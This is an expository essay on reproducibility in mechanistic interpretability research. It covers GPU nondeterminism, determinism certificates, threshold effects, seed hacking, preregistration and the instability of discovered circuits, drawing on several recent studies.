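A single tolerance suits a small study with one kind of calculation. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, instead states the expected variation separately for each result. The study investigates which attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) a language model relies on when it assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The list of results gives the files, the script, the seeds and the expected value for each, and usually the kinds of nondeterminism that affect it:

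| Kind of calculation | Expected variation |
|---|---|
| Generating text | The same seed can give different text on another GPU, library build or batch, so only overall scores should match |
| Forward passes on saved text | The model's preference for a token differs by a median of 0.045 between two GPU types |
| Training | A run with the same seed on other hardware differs by about 0.005 in micro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 |

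The preference in the second row is the token's logit minus a combined logit for competing tokens. The median preference is about 6 for the first letter of a diagnosis code, so a change of 0.045 will rarely affect which letter the model picks. The list also has a label for one comparison method whose training runs are not bitwise reproducible. Counts of events in saved text have no tolerance because a rerun should reproduce them exactly.

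A replicator learns much more from this than from one seed and a GPU model. If they retrain a model and get a micro-F1 of 0.150 instead of 0.155, the difference is within the expected range. But the training figure comes from a single repeated run, so a second repeat could easily differ by more.

### What a determinism certificate certifies

Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, states explicitly that one repeat can establish little. The study concerns training dynamics rather than interpretability, but its method applies to both. Adam adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator of each update, so a larger ε means smaller steps. While a small transformer trained, Kyo calculated how far the output weights for one rare token would have moved under a larger ε with the same gradients. In real training runs with ε 10,000 times as large, these weights moved 8.9 to 11.4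 times as far as the calculation predicted.

The comparison is valid only if the extra calculations leave training unchanged, much as a read-only hook should leave a model's output unchanged. Kyo tested this with pairs of shorter runs on each machine, one with a set of extra calculations and one without. The test compared the runs entry by entry for one of the model's two output layers, and compared hashes of the weights and the optimiser's state for the other.

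Kyo also repeated one of the main runs for its full 60,000 steps on the same machine, without the side computations. Across the 220,925 entries compared, the only differences were ones Kyo had declared. Kyo calls this a certificate and adds that a single repeat is "neither a rate nor a floor". The repeat shows that these two runs matched, but not what share of runs would match or how much noise to expect.

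Some arithmetic supports the warning. If each repeat independently has a probability p of differing from the original, and n repeats all match, the 95% upper limit on p is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one matching repeat, the 95% confidence upper limit on p, the probability that a repeat differs from the original run, is 95%. Ten matching repeats lower the limit to 26%, and it takes 59 to reach 5%. The large number of entries doesn't lower these limits, because all of them come from the same pair of runs and an early difference in training would spread to most of the later entries.

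Some of Kyo's comparisons combined runs from two machines. For each of five seeds, a run on one machine matched its counterpart in all 214,359 entries. Kyo treats each match as a check of those particular runs and doesn't claim that the machines agree in general.

Kyo also reports gaps in the certificates. The main runs for one of the two output layers had no full-length repeat and were checked only with the shorter tests. A restart of the host computer left a wider model without a certificate, and Kyo recorded it as missing instead of substituting an earlier one.

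Here too, as with the run time in Bal's result file, hashes failed to match although the scientific results had not changed. Kyo anonymised the project's files for release, replacing machine names and translating Chinese lines into English, then ran the built-in tests of 66 scripts on the new copy. Fifty scripts passed, thirteen stopped because they require the exact original bytes of files that the anonymisation had changed, and three needed material that the copy left out.

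### The same code on another GPU

Liu and Chen (2026) found a much larger difference when they repeated part of their study, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, on another GPU. They were testing whether a successful patch works through the model's own mechanism or through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary prompts. To create cases with a known answer, they added artificial pathways to GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways stay inactive on the study's prompts, but some patches activate them. A patch that produces the intended answer only while the pathways are on is a wrong-mechanism success.

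Liu and Chen then tested methods for detecting these cases and evaluated each by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

The rerun used one configuration of GPT-2 small, with the same code and seed as the original run. It ran on an NVIDIA H20, a data-centre GPU, whereas the original run used a consumer GPU.

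| Measure | Original GPU | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful interventions | 1,024 | 853 |
| Wrong-mechanism successes among them | 246 (24%) | 66 (8%) |
| AUROC of an earlier detection algorithm | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| AUROC of a distance measure (Mahalanobis) | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| AUROC of their own main method | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| AUROC of another distance measure (local PCA) | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The earlier algorithm's AUROC fell by 0.21, leaving it no better than guessing. With only 66 positive cases, the standard error is about 0.04, so a smaller sample explains little of the drop. Scores were much more stable on another question, whether the added pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the chosen answer. On that question, the main method scored 1.00 on both GPUs, and no method's score changed by more than 0.05.

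Liu and Chen name two causes but did not test them separately. One is distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction to patch. This search is a short training process, so small numerical differences can grow as it runs, even though the model's weights stay fixed.

The other is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same line, and rounding can affect which one the software returns. This could matter a great deal because Liu and Chen placed the artificial pathways along directions within the spaces that the SVD finds. Suppose a script uses a seed to draw the coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 and builds the direction 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂. If another GPU returns −v₂, the same coefficients give 0.6v₁ − 0.8v₂, which is a very different direction.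 The cosine similarity of the two is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

If the code works this way, the H20 run contained different artificial pathways, which would help explain why the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell by almost three quarters. Switching GPUs would then be more like changing the seed than adding rounding noise. Researchers can separate the two effects by saving the pathways and learned directions on one GPU and loading them on the other.

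Liu and Chen responded by reporting only averages over many configurations. This is reasonable, and their main method still scored highest or tied for highest on both GPUs. But they reran only one of 928 configurations, so nobody knows whether a shift of 0.21 is typical.

### An early case with visual explanations

Researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had encountered a similar problem with image networks. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) trained a small TensorFlow network to distinguish cats from dogs, using fixed seeds and the deterministic settings available to them. They then applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a classification.

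Training was repeatable on each machine, but the results differed between machines. The network reached 84.9% accuracy when trained on a GPU and 83.6% when trained on a CPU. The GPU-trained network correctly classified a photograph of a Chow, a breed of dog, with 88% confidence, while the CPU-trained network classified the same photograph as a cat with 76% confidence. The regions highlighted for the two networks also differed. A second network design gave a correct answer when trained on one CPU and a wrong answer, with 100% confidence, when trained on another.

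Training had produced two different networks, and Grad-CAM was applied to each one separately, so the photograph was not a borderline case decided by rounding. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich describe the weights as completely different, but each of the nine first-layer weights they print has the same sign on both machines, and some are close in value, such as 0.069 and 0.066. This suggests that the two networks started from the same initial weights and diverged during training.

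Pretrained networks gave much more consistent results. Inception V3, for example, identified a cocker spaniel with a probability of 0.567626 on a CPU and 0.567619 on a GPU. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich call such results identical, which is true for most practical purposes but not bit for bit.

To make the second design deterministic on a GPU, the researchers had to replace one type of convolution and remove the skip connections. They said the result had little in common with the original design. TensorFlow has since added a general switch for deterministic operations, so this part of the study is mainly of historical interest. However, results still differ between machines, as the H20 rerun shows.

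### Errors outside the hashed files

A hash check covers only the files it includes, so it can't detect a sentence that misdescribes a correct number. Bal's article contains such a sentence. According to the abstract, up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 threshold in the degraded autoencoder are inert. In the body of the article, this figure comes from 17 of 22 matched pairs, and only one of those 17 reached the threshold. In the hash-checked rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed (17%) were inert. The abstract's 9% figure for the good autoencoder does fit its description, because all 22 features passed.

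Leventi-Peetz and Östreich made a different kind of error, in the text rather than the computation. They write that the probability of "Persian cat" rose from 0.5% to 30% after they cut the animals' paws out of a picture, but their table gives 0.030, which is 3%. The sentence would be wrong even if every machine reproduced the table.

Kyo uses a script to reduce such errors. It generates the numbers in the main text from the recorded results and rejects any decimal typed by hand. A similar system would probably have prevented the 30%, which is the wrong number, but not the 77%, which is correct for 17 of 22 but wrongly described. Catching that mistake requires someone to compare the sentence with the definition of the count.

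### Thresholds and top-k selections

Many interpretability results are counts or shortlists, which can change even when the underlying numbers barely change. Suppose a study counts the scores that are at least t, and a rerun changes each score by at most δ. The count can change only if some score is within δ of t. A list of the k highest scores can change only if the kth and (k + 1)th scores are at most 2δ apart. How closely the scores are packed near the cut-off therefore matters more than the size of the numerical difference.

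In one step of Saha Roy's study, a search program scores thousands of diagnosis codes and keeps a shortlist for each patient. When Saha Roy reran it, the new shortlist matched the stored one exactly for only 53 of 150 patients, because CPU and GPU scores ordered the codes near the cut-off differently. The lists were still almost the same, with a median overlap of 0.9993 on a scale where 1 means identical. In another check, two GPU types selected exactly the same 40 attention heads.

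Swapping one item may be harmless in a long shortlist of codes but not in a short list of heads. Saha Roy measured how much of a model's decision returns when the outputs of selected heads are copied into a run on another patient's record. In one trained model, the eight top-ranked heads restored 0.133 of a decision. Putting one particular head in eighth place raised this to 0.572. The top 40 heads restored 0.892. The change in the ranking was deliberate, but rounding could have the same effect if two heads nearly tied for eighth place.

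Small changes can also have a large effect on percentages from small samples. Bal also audited a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and law. Seven matches reached a lower similarity threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven (14%) was inert. If one match changed status, the inert share would become 0% or 29%. Bal recommends reporting such results at several thresholds and layers, never as a single number, but reports this one at only one threshold and one layer.

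Cut-offs can also exaggerate differences between seeds. One of Kyo's measures equals 1 when a side computation fully accounts for an observed gap. A rule fixed in advance counted values from 0.75 to 1 as an explanation and values above 1 as out of range. In one set of comparisons, seed 0 passed with 0.9894, while seeds 1 and 2 failed with 1.0036 and 1.0021, although all three values mean nearly the same thing. Kyo acknowledges the lack of a margin around 1 as a limitation and left the rule unchanged.

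Saving the scores behind a count or shortlist makes such changes easy to diagnose. In the GPT-2 experiment, a researcher might publish the ten patches with the largest effects. If a rerun lists a different tenth patch, another lab needs all 60 effects to tell whether the tenth and eleventh were nearly tied or something went wrong.

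## What identical reruns add to a confirmatory claim

A shortlist drawn from the 60 patches is exploratory. If the researcher then claims that the top patch matters, the claim needs a test on new prompts, and an identical rerun on the old prompts can't replace that test.

### Why the data that suggested a claim can't test it

Suppose none of the 60 patches has a real effect, and the choice of prompts gives each measured effect an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of the 60 measured effects will then average about 0.046. A deterministic rerun on the same prompts returns the same value, while the same patch would average 0 on new prompts. If the researcher instead tests each patch at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

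Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call this circular reasoning. They point out that a significance test means little unless the reader knows how many tests the researcher ran. Even an honest count may be too low, because the data can influence which tests a researcher thinks of running. For example, someone who sees a large effect at the tenth position may never test the eleventh.

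Neuroscientists call the same mistake double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in a group of neurons, then split them by initial activity. The neurons with low initial activity appear to respond. But some were low only by chance, and those will tend to rise at the next measurement even if the treatment does nothing.

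Interpretability researchers can avoid this by using separate prompts for each stage. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selects attention heads on one set of prompts, computes the replacement values on a second, and measures the effect on a third, with different names and sentence templates. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranks 784 heads by their attention patterns, removes the top 32 one at a time on separate prompts, and selects eight. On 256 further prompts, removing those eight had a much larger effect than removing matched control heads.

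### Pre-registration and its limits

Pre-registration means committing to an analysis plan before knowing the results, usually by posting the plan to a registry that records the date. Researchers can still explore their data, but readers can see which analyses they planned. For the GPT-2 experiment, researchers might predict that patching the sixth block at the changed name restores at least 0.10 of the behaviour on average over 300 new prompts. They would also specify the formula for the effect, the prompt generator, the seed and the rule for excluding prompts.

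*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part form. Before training a model, researchers register the question, data, metrics, thresholds and baselines. Before opening the test data, they register the final method and its seeds, and disclose any use they have already made of the test data. Six doctoral students tried the form on a prediction task. At the second stage, one realised they had forgotten to set a seed, and could still correct this because they hadn't seen the test results. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described going back to the test data, which would bias the final score unless they reported it.

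Evidence that pre-registration improves research is mixed. Nosek and colleagues acknowledge that the supporting evidence is mostly correlational. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't pre-registered. The pre-registered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference doesn't require pre-registration at all. This is correct in principle, because a test is valid if the data didn't influence the choice of test, and registration mainly gives readers a way to check that.

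The check is weaker when an experiment is quick to run. GPT-2 small can process 300 prompts within minutes, so a researcher could run the experiment privately, register a plan that is certain to pass, and run it again. The registration would predate the second run, and that run would match the published bits. A partial remedy is to generate the test prompts from a public random number drawn after the registration date, such as a lottery result.

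### Verifying that the frozen code produced the number

The first argument for bitwise reproducibility is that a reader can rerun the registered code and confirm the reported result. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 0.1012 and the reader gets 0.0987. If runs normally vary by 0.01, the reader can't tell whether the difference is noise or the researcher changed an exclusion rule after registering the plan. If the pipeline is deterministic and the environment is the same, something else must have changed, and the reader can look for it.

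A result may fail to reproduce for an innocent reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a case where a software dependency had changed, though the difference looked like ordinary variation between seeds. The project now records the model revision, the versions of the inference engine and CUDA, the kernel flags and a hash of the evaluation script. Restoring the recorded versions should reproduce the exact number if the pipeline is deterministic. A noisy pipeline would produce only a similar number, so the diagnosis would remain uncertain.

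A bitwise match supports only the claim that this code gives this number in this environment. It can't show when the researcher wrote the code or how many other versions they tried. For many results, an approximate match is enough. If the threshold is 0.10 and the paper reports 0.40, a reader who gets 0.39 has confirmed that the result passes. An exact match is most useful when a result is close to its threshold or when the reader suspects a small change in the code.

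### Assigning a difference to the patch

The second argument concerns the comparison between a patched and an unpatched run:

measured difference = effect of the patch + (error in patched run − error in unpatched run)

Error here means the variation between identical runs. In a deterministic pipeline it is zero, so any difference between runs with and without the intervention comes from the intervention, including side effects of the hook's code. A null intervention can detect these side effects.

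The unpatched run must differ from the patched run only in the patch. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tests this for AI agents, where a researcher might edit earlier steps to find out which one caused a failure. Two fresh runs with the same seed agreed in all 24 states tested. But when the researchers restored an exact snapshot of a state in a newly seeded process, the continuation differed from the original in 9 of 24 states in one set of tests and 20 of 24 in another. The snapshot didn't include the position in the random number stream, and restoring that too removed every difference.

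Five copies restored without the random stream agreed with each other in all 24 states. A researcher who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay worked. A patching study should therefore check that its null intervention matches the original unpatched run, because two null interventions can agree with each other while sharing the same mistake.

Rounding also limits this argument. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied two groups of attention heads that help GPT-2 small identify indirect objects. Name Mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads make them pay less attention to the repeated name. The researchers wanted to know whether a Name Mover's effect stays the same when an S-Inhibition head changes, so they replaced the outputs of both heads, separately and together,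 and computed

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Here Y is the logit difference, u and v are replacement outputs for the S-Inhibition head and the Name Mover, and a 0 in place of u or v means that head keeps its original output. Suppose Y is 3.0 originally, 2.0 with only the first head replaced and 2.5 with only the second replaced. If replacing both gives 1.5, T is 0 and the two effects add up. If it gives 1.7, T is 0.2, so the effect of replacing the Name Mover depends on whether the S-Inhibition head is also replaced.

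T combines four measurements, so if each has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in T has standard deviation 2σ. In the first experiment, the typical size of T was 0.007 logits in the median case, or 2.6% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Errors of 0.01 logits in each measurement would have hidden it.

Kadu and colleagues then pre-registered a replication on 24 new prompts. They measured numerical noise by rerunning everything in reverse order with a batch size of 7 instead of 16. T was more than ten times the noise in all 281 cases with heads from the published circuit, but in only 111 of 268 cases with control heads. They therefore left the comparison with the control heads unresolved. T met both registered limits on its size for all eight sentence templates, but the plan required every criterion to pass, so they still call the overall result exploratory.

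An identical rerun would have given a noise estimate of exactly 0, so any nonzero T for a control head, however small, would have looked like a real effect. When runs are deterministic, a difference between the patched and unpatched runs shows that the patch caused it on this machine, but not that it is larger than rounding error.

### Rerunning until the result passes

The third argument is that an analyst can't repeat a deterministic experiment until noise carries the result over the threshold. Suppose the true effect is 0.095, the registered threshold is 0.10, and rerun noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. The threshold is half a standard deviation above the true effect, so one run passes with probability

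P(Z > 0.5) ≈ 0.31

where Z is a standard normal variable. The chance that at least one of n independent runs passes is 1 − 0.69ⁿ:

| Runs | Chance that the best one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 97.5% |

The best of ten runs averages 0.110, so the published effect would also be too large. An honest analyst could make this mistake by blaming the first low result on a bad GPU, rerunning the experiment, and no longer looking for problems once it passes.

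If the pipeline is deterministic, all ten runs return the same number, so repeating the experiment gains the analyst nothing. But determinism doesn't reduce the initial 31%. If the pinned environment happens to round the result up to 0.103, the experiment passes on every rerun even though the true effect is below the threshold.

Averaging protects better against this error. The mean of ten noisy runs has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so it exceeds 0.10 only 5.7% of the time. An analyst could register a rule based on this mean without making the runs deterministic. But readers would have to trust that the analyst ran the experiment exactly ten times, whereas they can check a deterministic result by rerunning it.

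The argument also depends on the size of the noise. If its standard deviation were 0.001, a single run would pass about once in 3.5 million attempts, and rerunning would be pointless anyway. Forward-only patching on one's own GPU often has no rerun noise. The problem is more serious for studies that train a component.

### Choosing among seeds

An analyst with a deterministic pipeline can still change the seed. If results vary between seeds as much as they did between reruns in the example, the best of ten seeds passes 97.5% of the time, and rerunning that seed will reproduce its result exactly.

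Results often vary more between seeds than between reruns. Suppose the average effect over all seeds is 0.05, half the threshold, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.03. One seed passes 4.8% of the time, the best of ten 39%, and the best of a hundred 99%. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) scanned up to 10,000 seeds for an image classifier, so a search of this size is feasible for small models.

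*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the term "seed hacking" for choosing seeds that give favourable results, and simulates it 1,000 times for a method with no real advantage over its baseline. With randomly chosen seeds, a test at the 5% level should wrongly favour the method about 50 times. If the analyst instead chose the best of 20 independent comparisons each time, the expected number would be about 640.

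*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classifies model selection as a safe use of random seeds. In model selection, researchers train with several seeds and keep the model that does best on validation data. This is safe only if they measure the final result on separate test data. If they choose the seed by looking at the test result, the test is no longer independent.

Registering the seeds in advance prevents an analyst from choosing them after seeing the results. A convention for generating seeds can also help. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025), from a physics collaboration, recommends deriving each seed from a hash of the dataset's name, so that readers don't have to wonder whether someone chose the seed for its result. An analyst could still try different names, so the registered plan should include the names and the hash function.

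Researchers could also choose the environment that gives a favorable result. Three batch sizes, two number formats and two attention backends give 12 deterministic pipelines, whose outputs differ in the last bits and may lead to different conclusions when a result is close. The plan therefore has to specify the environment as well as the seeds.

### The objection that a deterministic run is a sample of one

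*Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) gives an example of how a repeatable result can mislead. A program simulates a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step. With seed 439, the first ten steps all go up, which happens by chance about once in 1,024 walks. Every rerun with that seed gives the same ten steps, and someone who saw only this output might conclude that the walk always rises.

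Using a fixed seed can hide how much results vary between seeds. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) says that repeating a computation exactly requires the same seeds, but that a paper's claims should still hold with new ones.

The objection is sound, but it applies to studies that use only one seed. A researcher can make each run exactly repeatable and still use many seeds. If an experiment has S seeds and R reruns of each, the variance of the average result is

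σ²_seed / S + σ²_rerun / (S · R)

where σ_seed and σ_rerun are the standard deviations between seeds and between reruns. Suppose they are 0.03 and 0.01. Rerunning one seed 100 times gives a standard error of 0.030, because the reruns reduce only the second term. Running ten seeds once each gives 0.010. In a deterministic pipeline, each seed has a single result, which is equivalent to R = 1, so the researcher should spend the available computing time on more seeds.

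Kyo used this design for the study of Adam's ε, and writes that the noise that matters is between seeds. The rule counted the prediction as wrong if it was off by more than a factor of four. The prediction failed on all three registered seeds with ε 10,000 times as large, and passed on all three with ε 1,000 times as large. After committing these results, Kyo registered two more seeds and scored them separately. They gave the same pattern, but the passing predictions were close to the limit, off by a factor of 3.1 to 3.7 across the five seeds.

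The same reasoning applies to prompts and models. Rerunning GPT-2 small on the same 300 prompts doesn't show how it would respond to other prompts or how another trained copy would behave, and OpenAI released only one copy. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats each trained model as a sample from a population and argues that researchers need to say which part of a claim should carry over to other models. Trott searched Pythia, a family of open language models, for attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more. So a claim about when such heads form may generalise even if a claim about which layer they are in does not.

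### A pre-registered study of 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much a conclusion about a network depends on the researcher's choices. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who study the same model with the same tool would file the same explanation. The EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how they work, motivated the study.

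The study used automated methods to find the circuit behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. These methods score the 32,491 connections, or edges, between the model's components and keep the most important. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the objective used to score the edges (7 options)
- the ablation method, which determines what replaces an edge's normal value (7)
- the way of corrupting the prompts (4, for the five ablation methods that use corrupted prompts)
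- the metric for evaluating a circuit (4)
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size (3)
- the wording of the prompts (2)
- the seed (5)

Every option came from a published implementation. The ablation and corruption options give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations, so the full grid had 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. A library error crashed every attempt to run one objective, which left 15,840 specifications.

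Before the main run, Mahale registered the plan, the decision thresholds and a program that turns each circuit into a standard statement, for example that the behaviour depends on many components, mostly in early layers. Mahale also drafted an abstract in advance for each of the two possible outcomes. In 8,279 specifications, no circuit met the threshold rule, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim.

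The main measure was the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is 7,561 and n_c is the number of specifications that give claim c. The result was 0.732, so 73.2% of pairs disagreed, far above the registered threshold of 20%. The most common claim, with 41% of the specifications, attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers. The second most common, with 28%, attributed it to a few components in late layers.

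Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts had to make one of the choices in the same way:

| Choice standardised | Remaining F | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Ablation method | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Scoring objective | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Size threshold | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Corruption | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
| Prompt wording | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
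| Seed | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

Fixing the seed removed almost none of the disagreement. But the seed in this study selects which prompts go into the sample, so the 0.0009 is not evidence about nondeterministic kernels. It also doesn't measure how often changing only the seed would change a claim. It comes from comparing pairs that share a seed with all pairs, and most pairs that share a seed still differ in several other choices.

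Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. Among circuits with the same number of edges, F falls to 0.275, a larger reduction than from standardising any single choice. This is also lower than the F of 0.423 for random circuits at fixed size, so the circuits do contain information about the model. Without controlling for size, the random circuits appeared more consistent (0.677), because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component and always leads to the same claim.

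The remaining disagreement goes beyond wording. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on a given prompt about 60% of the time, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracy.

The 73.2% depends on the grid, which counts every specification equally, whereas real analysts might mostly use the same defaults. The threshold rule also discarded circuits unevenly, removing 78% of the specifications for one metric and 0.3% for another, and the second metric supplied just over half of the claims. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m but not yet run it.

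All the main results came from one software environment, and a script recomputes every headline number from the stored data, so the measurement of the analysts' disagreement is easy to verify. But even if each of the 7,561 claims were bitwise reproducible, most pairs would still conflict.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

Some of this instability comes from the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is an estimate from a sample and needs a measure of uncertainty. An edge's true importance is its average effect over all relevant prompts, but researchers estimate it from a limited number. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

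Averages can still be accurate despite this variation. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. The problem comes when the averages are used to choose which edges belong in the circuit, because edges with nearly equal scores can fall on either side of the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement (bootstrapping) and used each sample to find a circuit in the model. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges with that index share about 72 edges.

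Circuits were more stable when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, with an average index of 0.80. The researchers suggest that the general mechanism may be fairly robust even if individual edges aren't. But the two averages aren't directly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more bootstrap samples. A deterministic pipeline makes the results of this test easier to interpret, because any difference between two circuits must come from the prompts. But rerunning that pipeline on the original prompts always gives an index of 1, even if the circuit is unstable.

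### When several explanations fit perfectly

Even unlimited data might not single out one explanation. In the earlier *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

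The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit. They also looked for two candidate algorithms in the network and found 159 ways to match them to its neurons, including perfect matches for both.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

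These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2. It is also debatable whether an explanation must be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a model even if others fit equally well. But a claim to have found *the* mechanism needs evidence against the alternatives. A deterministic search might return the same one of the 85 circuits every time, making it look unique.

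High variance and multiple explanations are separate problems. A search can return the same circuit every time even though many others fit, and it can be unstable because it used too few prompts, even if only one circuit is correct.

### What a confirmatory report should state

Each item below prevents a particular failure:

- **The claim, metric, threshold and registration date.** Without them, an analyst who gets 0.095 can decide afterwards that 0.09 was the natural threshold.
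- **Which prompts suggested the claim and which tested it.** This prevents double dipping, where the largest of 60 noisy effects looks like a discovery.
- **Every seed, how the researcher chose it, and the generator it starts.** A full list prevents seed hacking. The generator matters because, as Bertrand and colleagues point out, the same seed can produce different internal states in different libraries.
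- **The number of complete runs, including failed and abandoned ones.** Otherwise the best of ten runs can pass for the only one.
- **The code version, model revision, pinned environment and output hashes.** If a number changes later, these records help to separate an edited script from an updated library.
- **The results of an exact rerun and a null intervention, both compared with the original run.** They prevent a leftover hook or a missing random state from looking like an effect of the patch.
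- **The effect at another batch size or precision.** This exposes an effect that consists only of rounding.
- **Separate results for each seed, prompt template and model.** A single average can hide the fact that the claim holds for only one of them.
- **Results under other defensible metrics and ablation methods.** In Mahale's study, these choices could change the explanation from early layers to late ones.
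- **For a circuit, its stability under resampling and any rival circuits that fit equally well.** This prevents readers from mistaking one of many possible explanations for the only one.
- **All exclusions and departures from the plan, with dates.** Nosek and colleagues recommend explaining each change and saying whether it came before or after the results, since a researcher who drops prompts afterwards can push a result over the threshold without touching the code or the seed.
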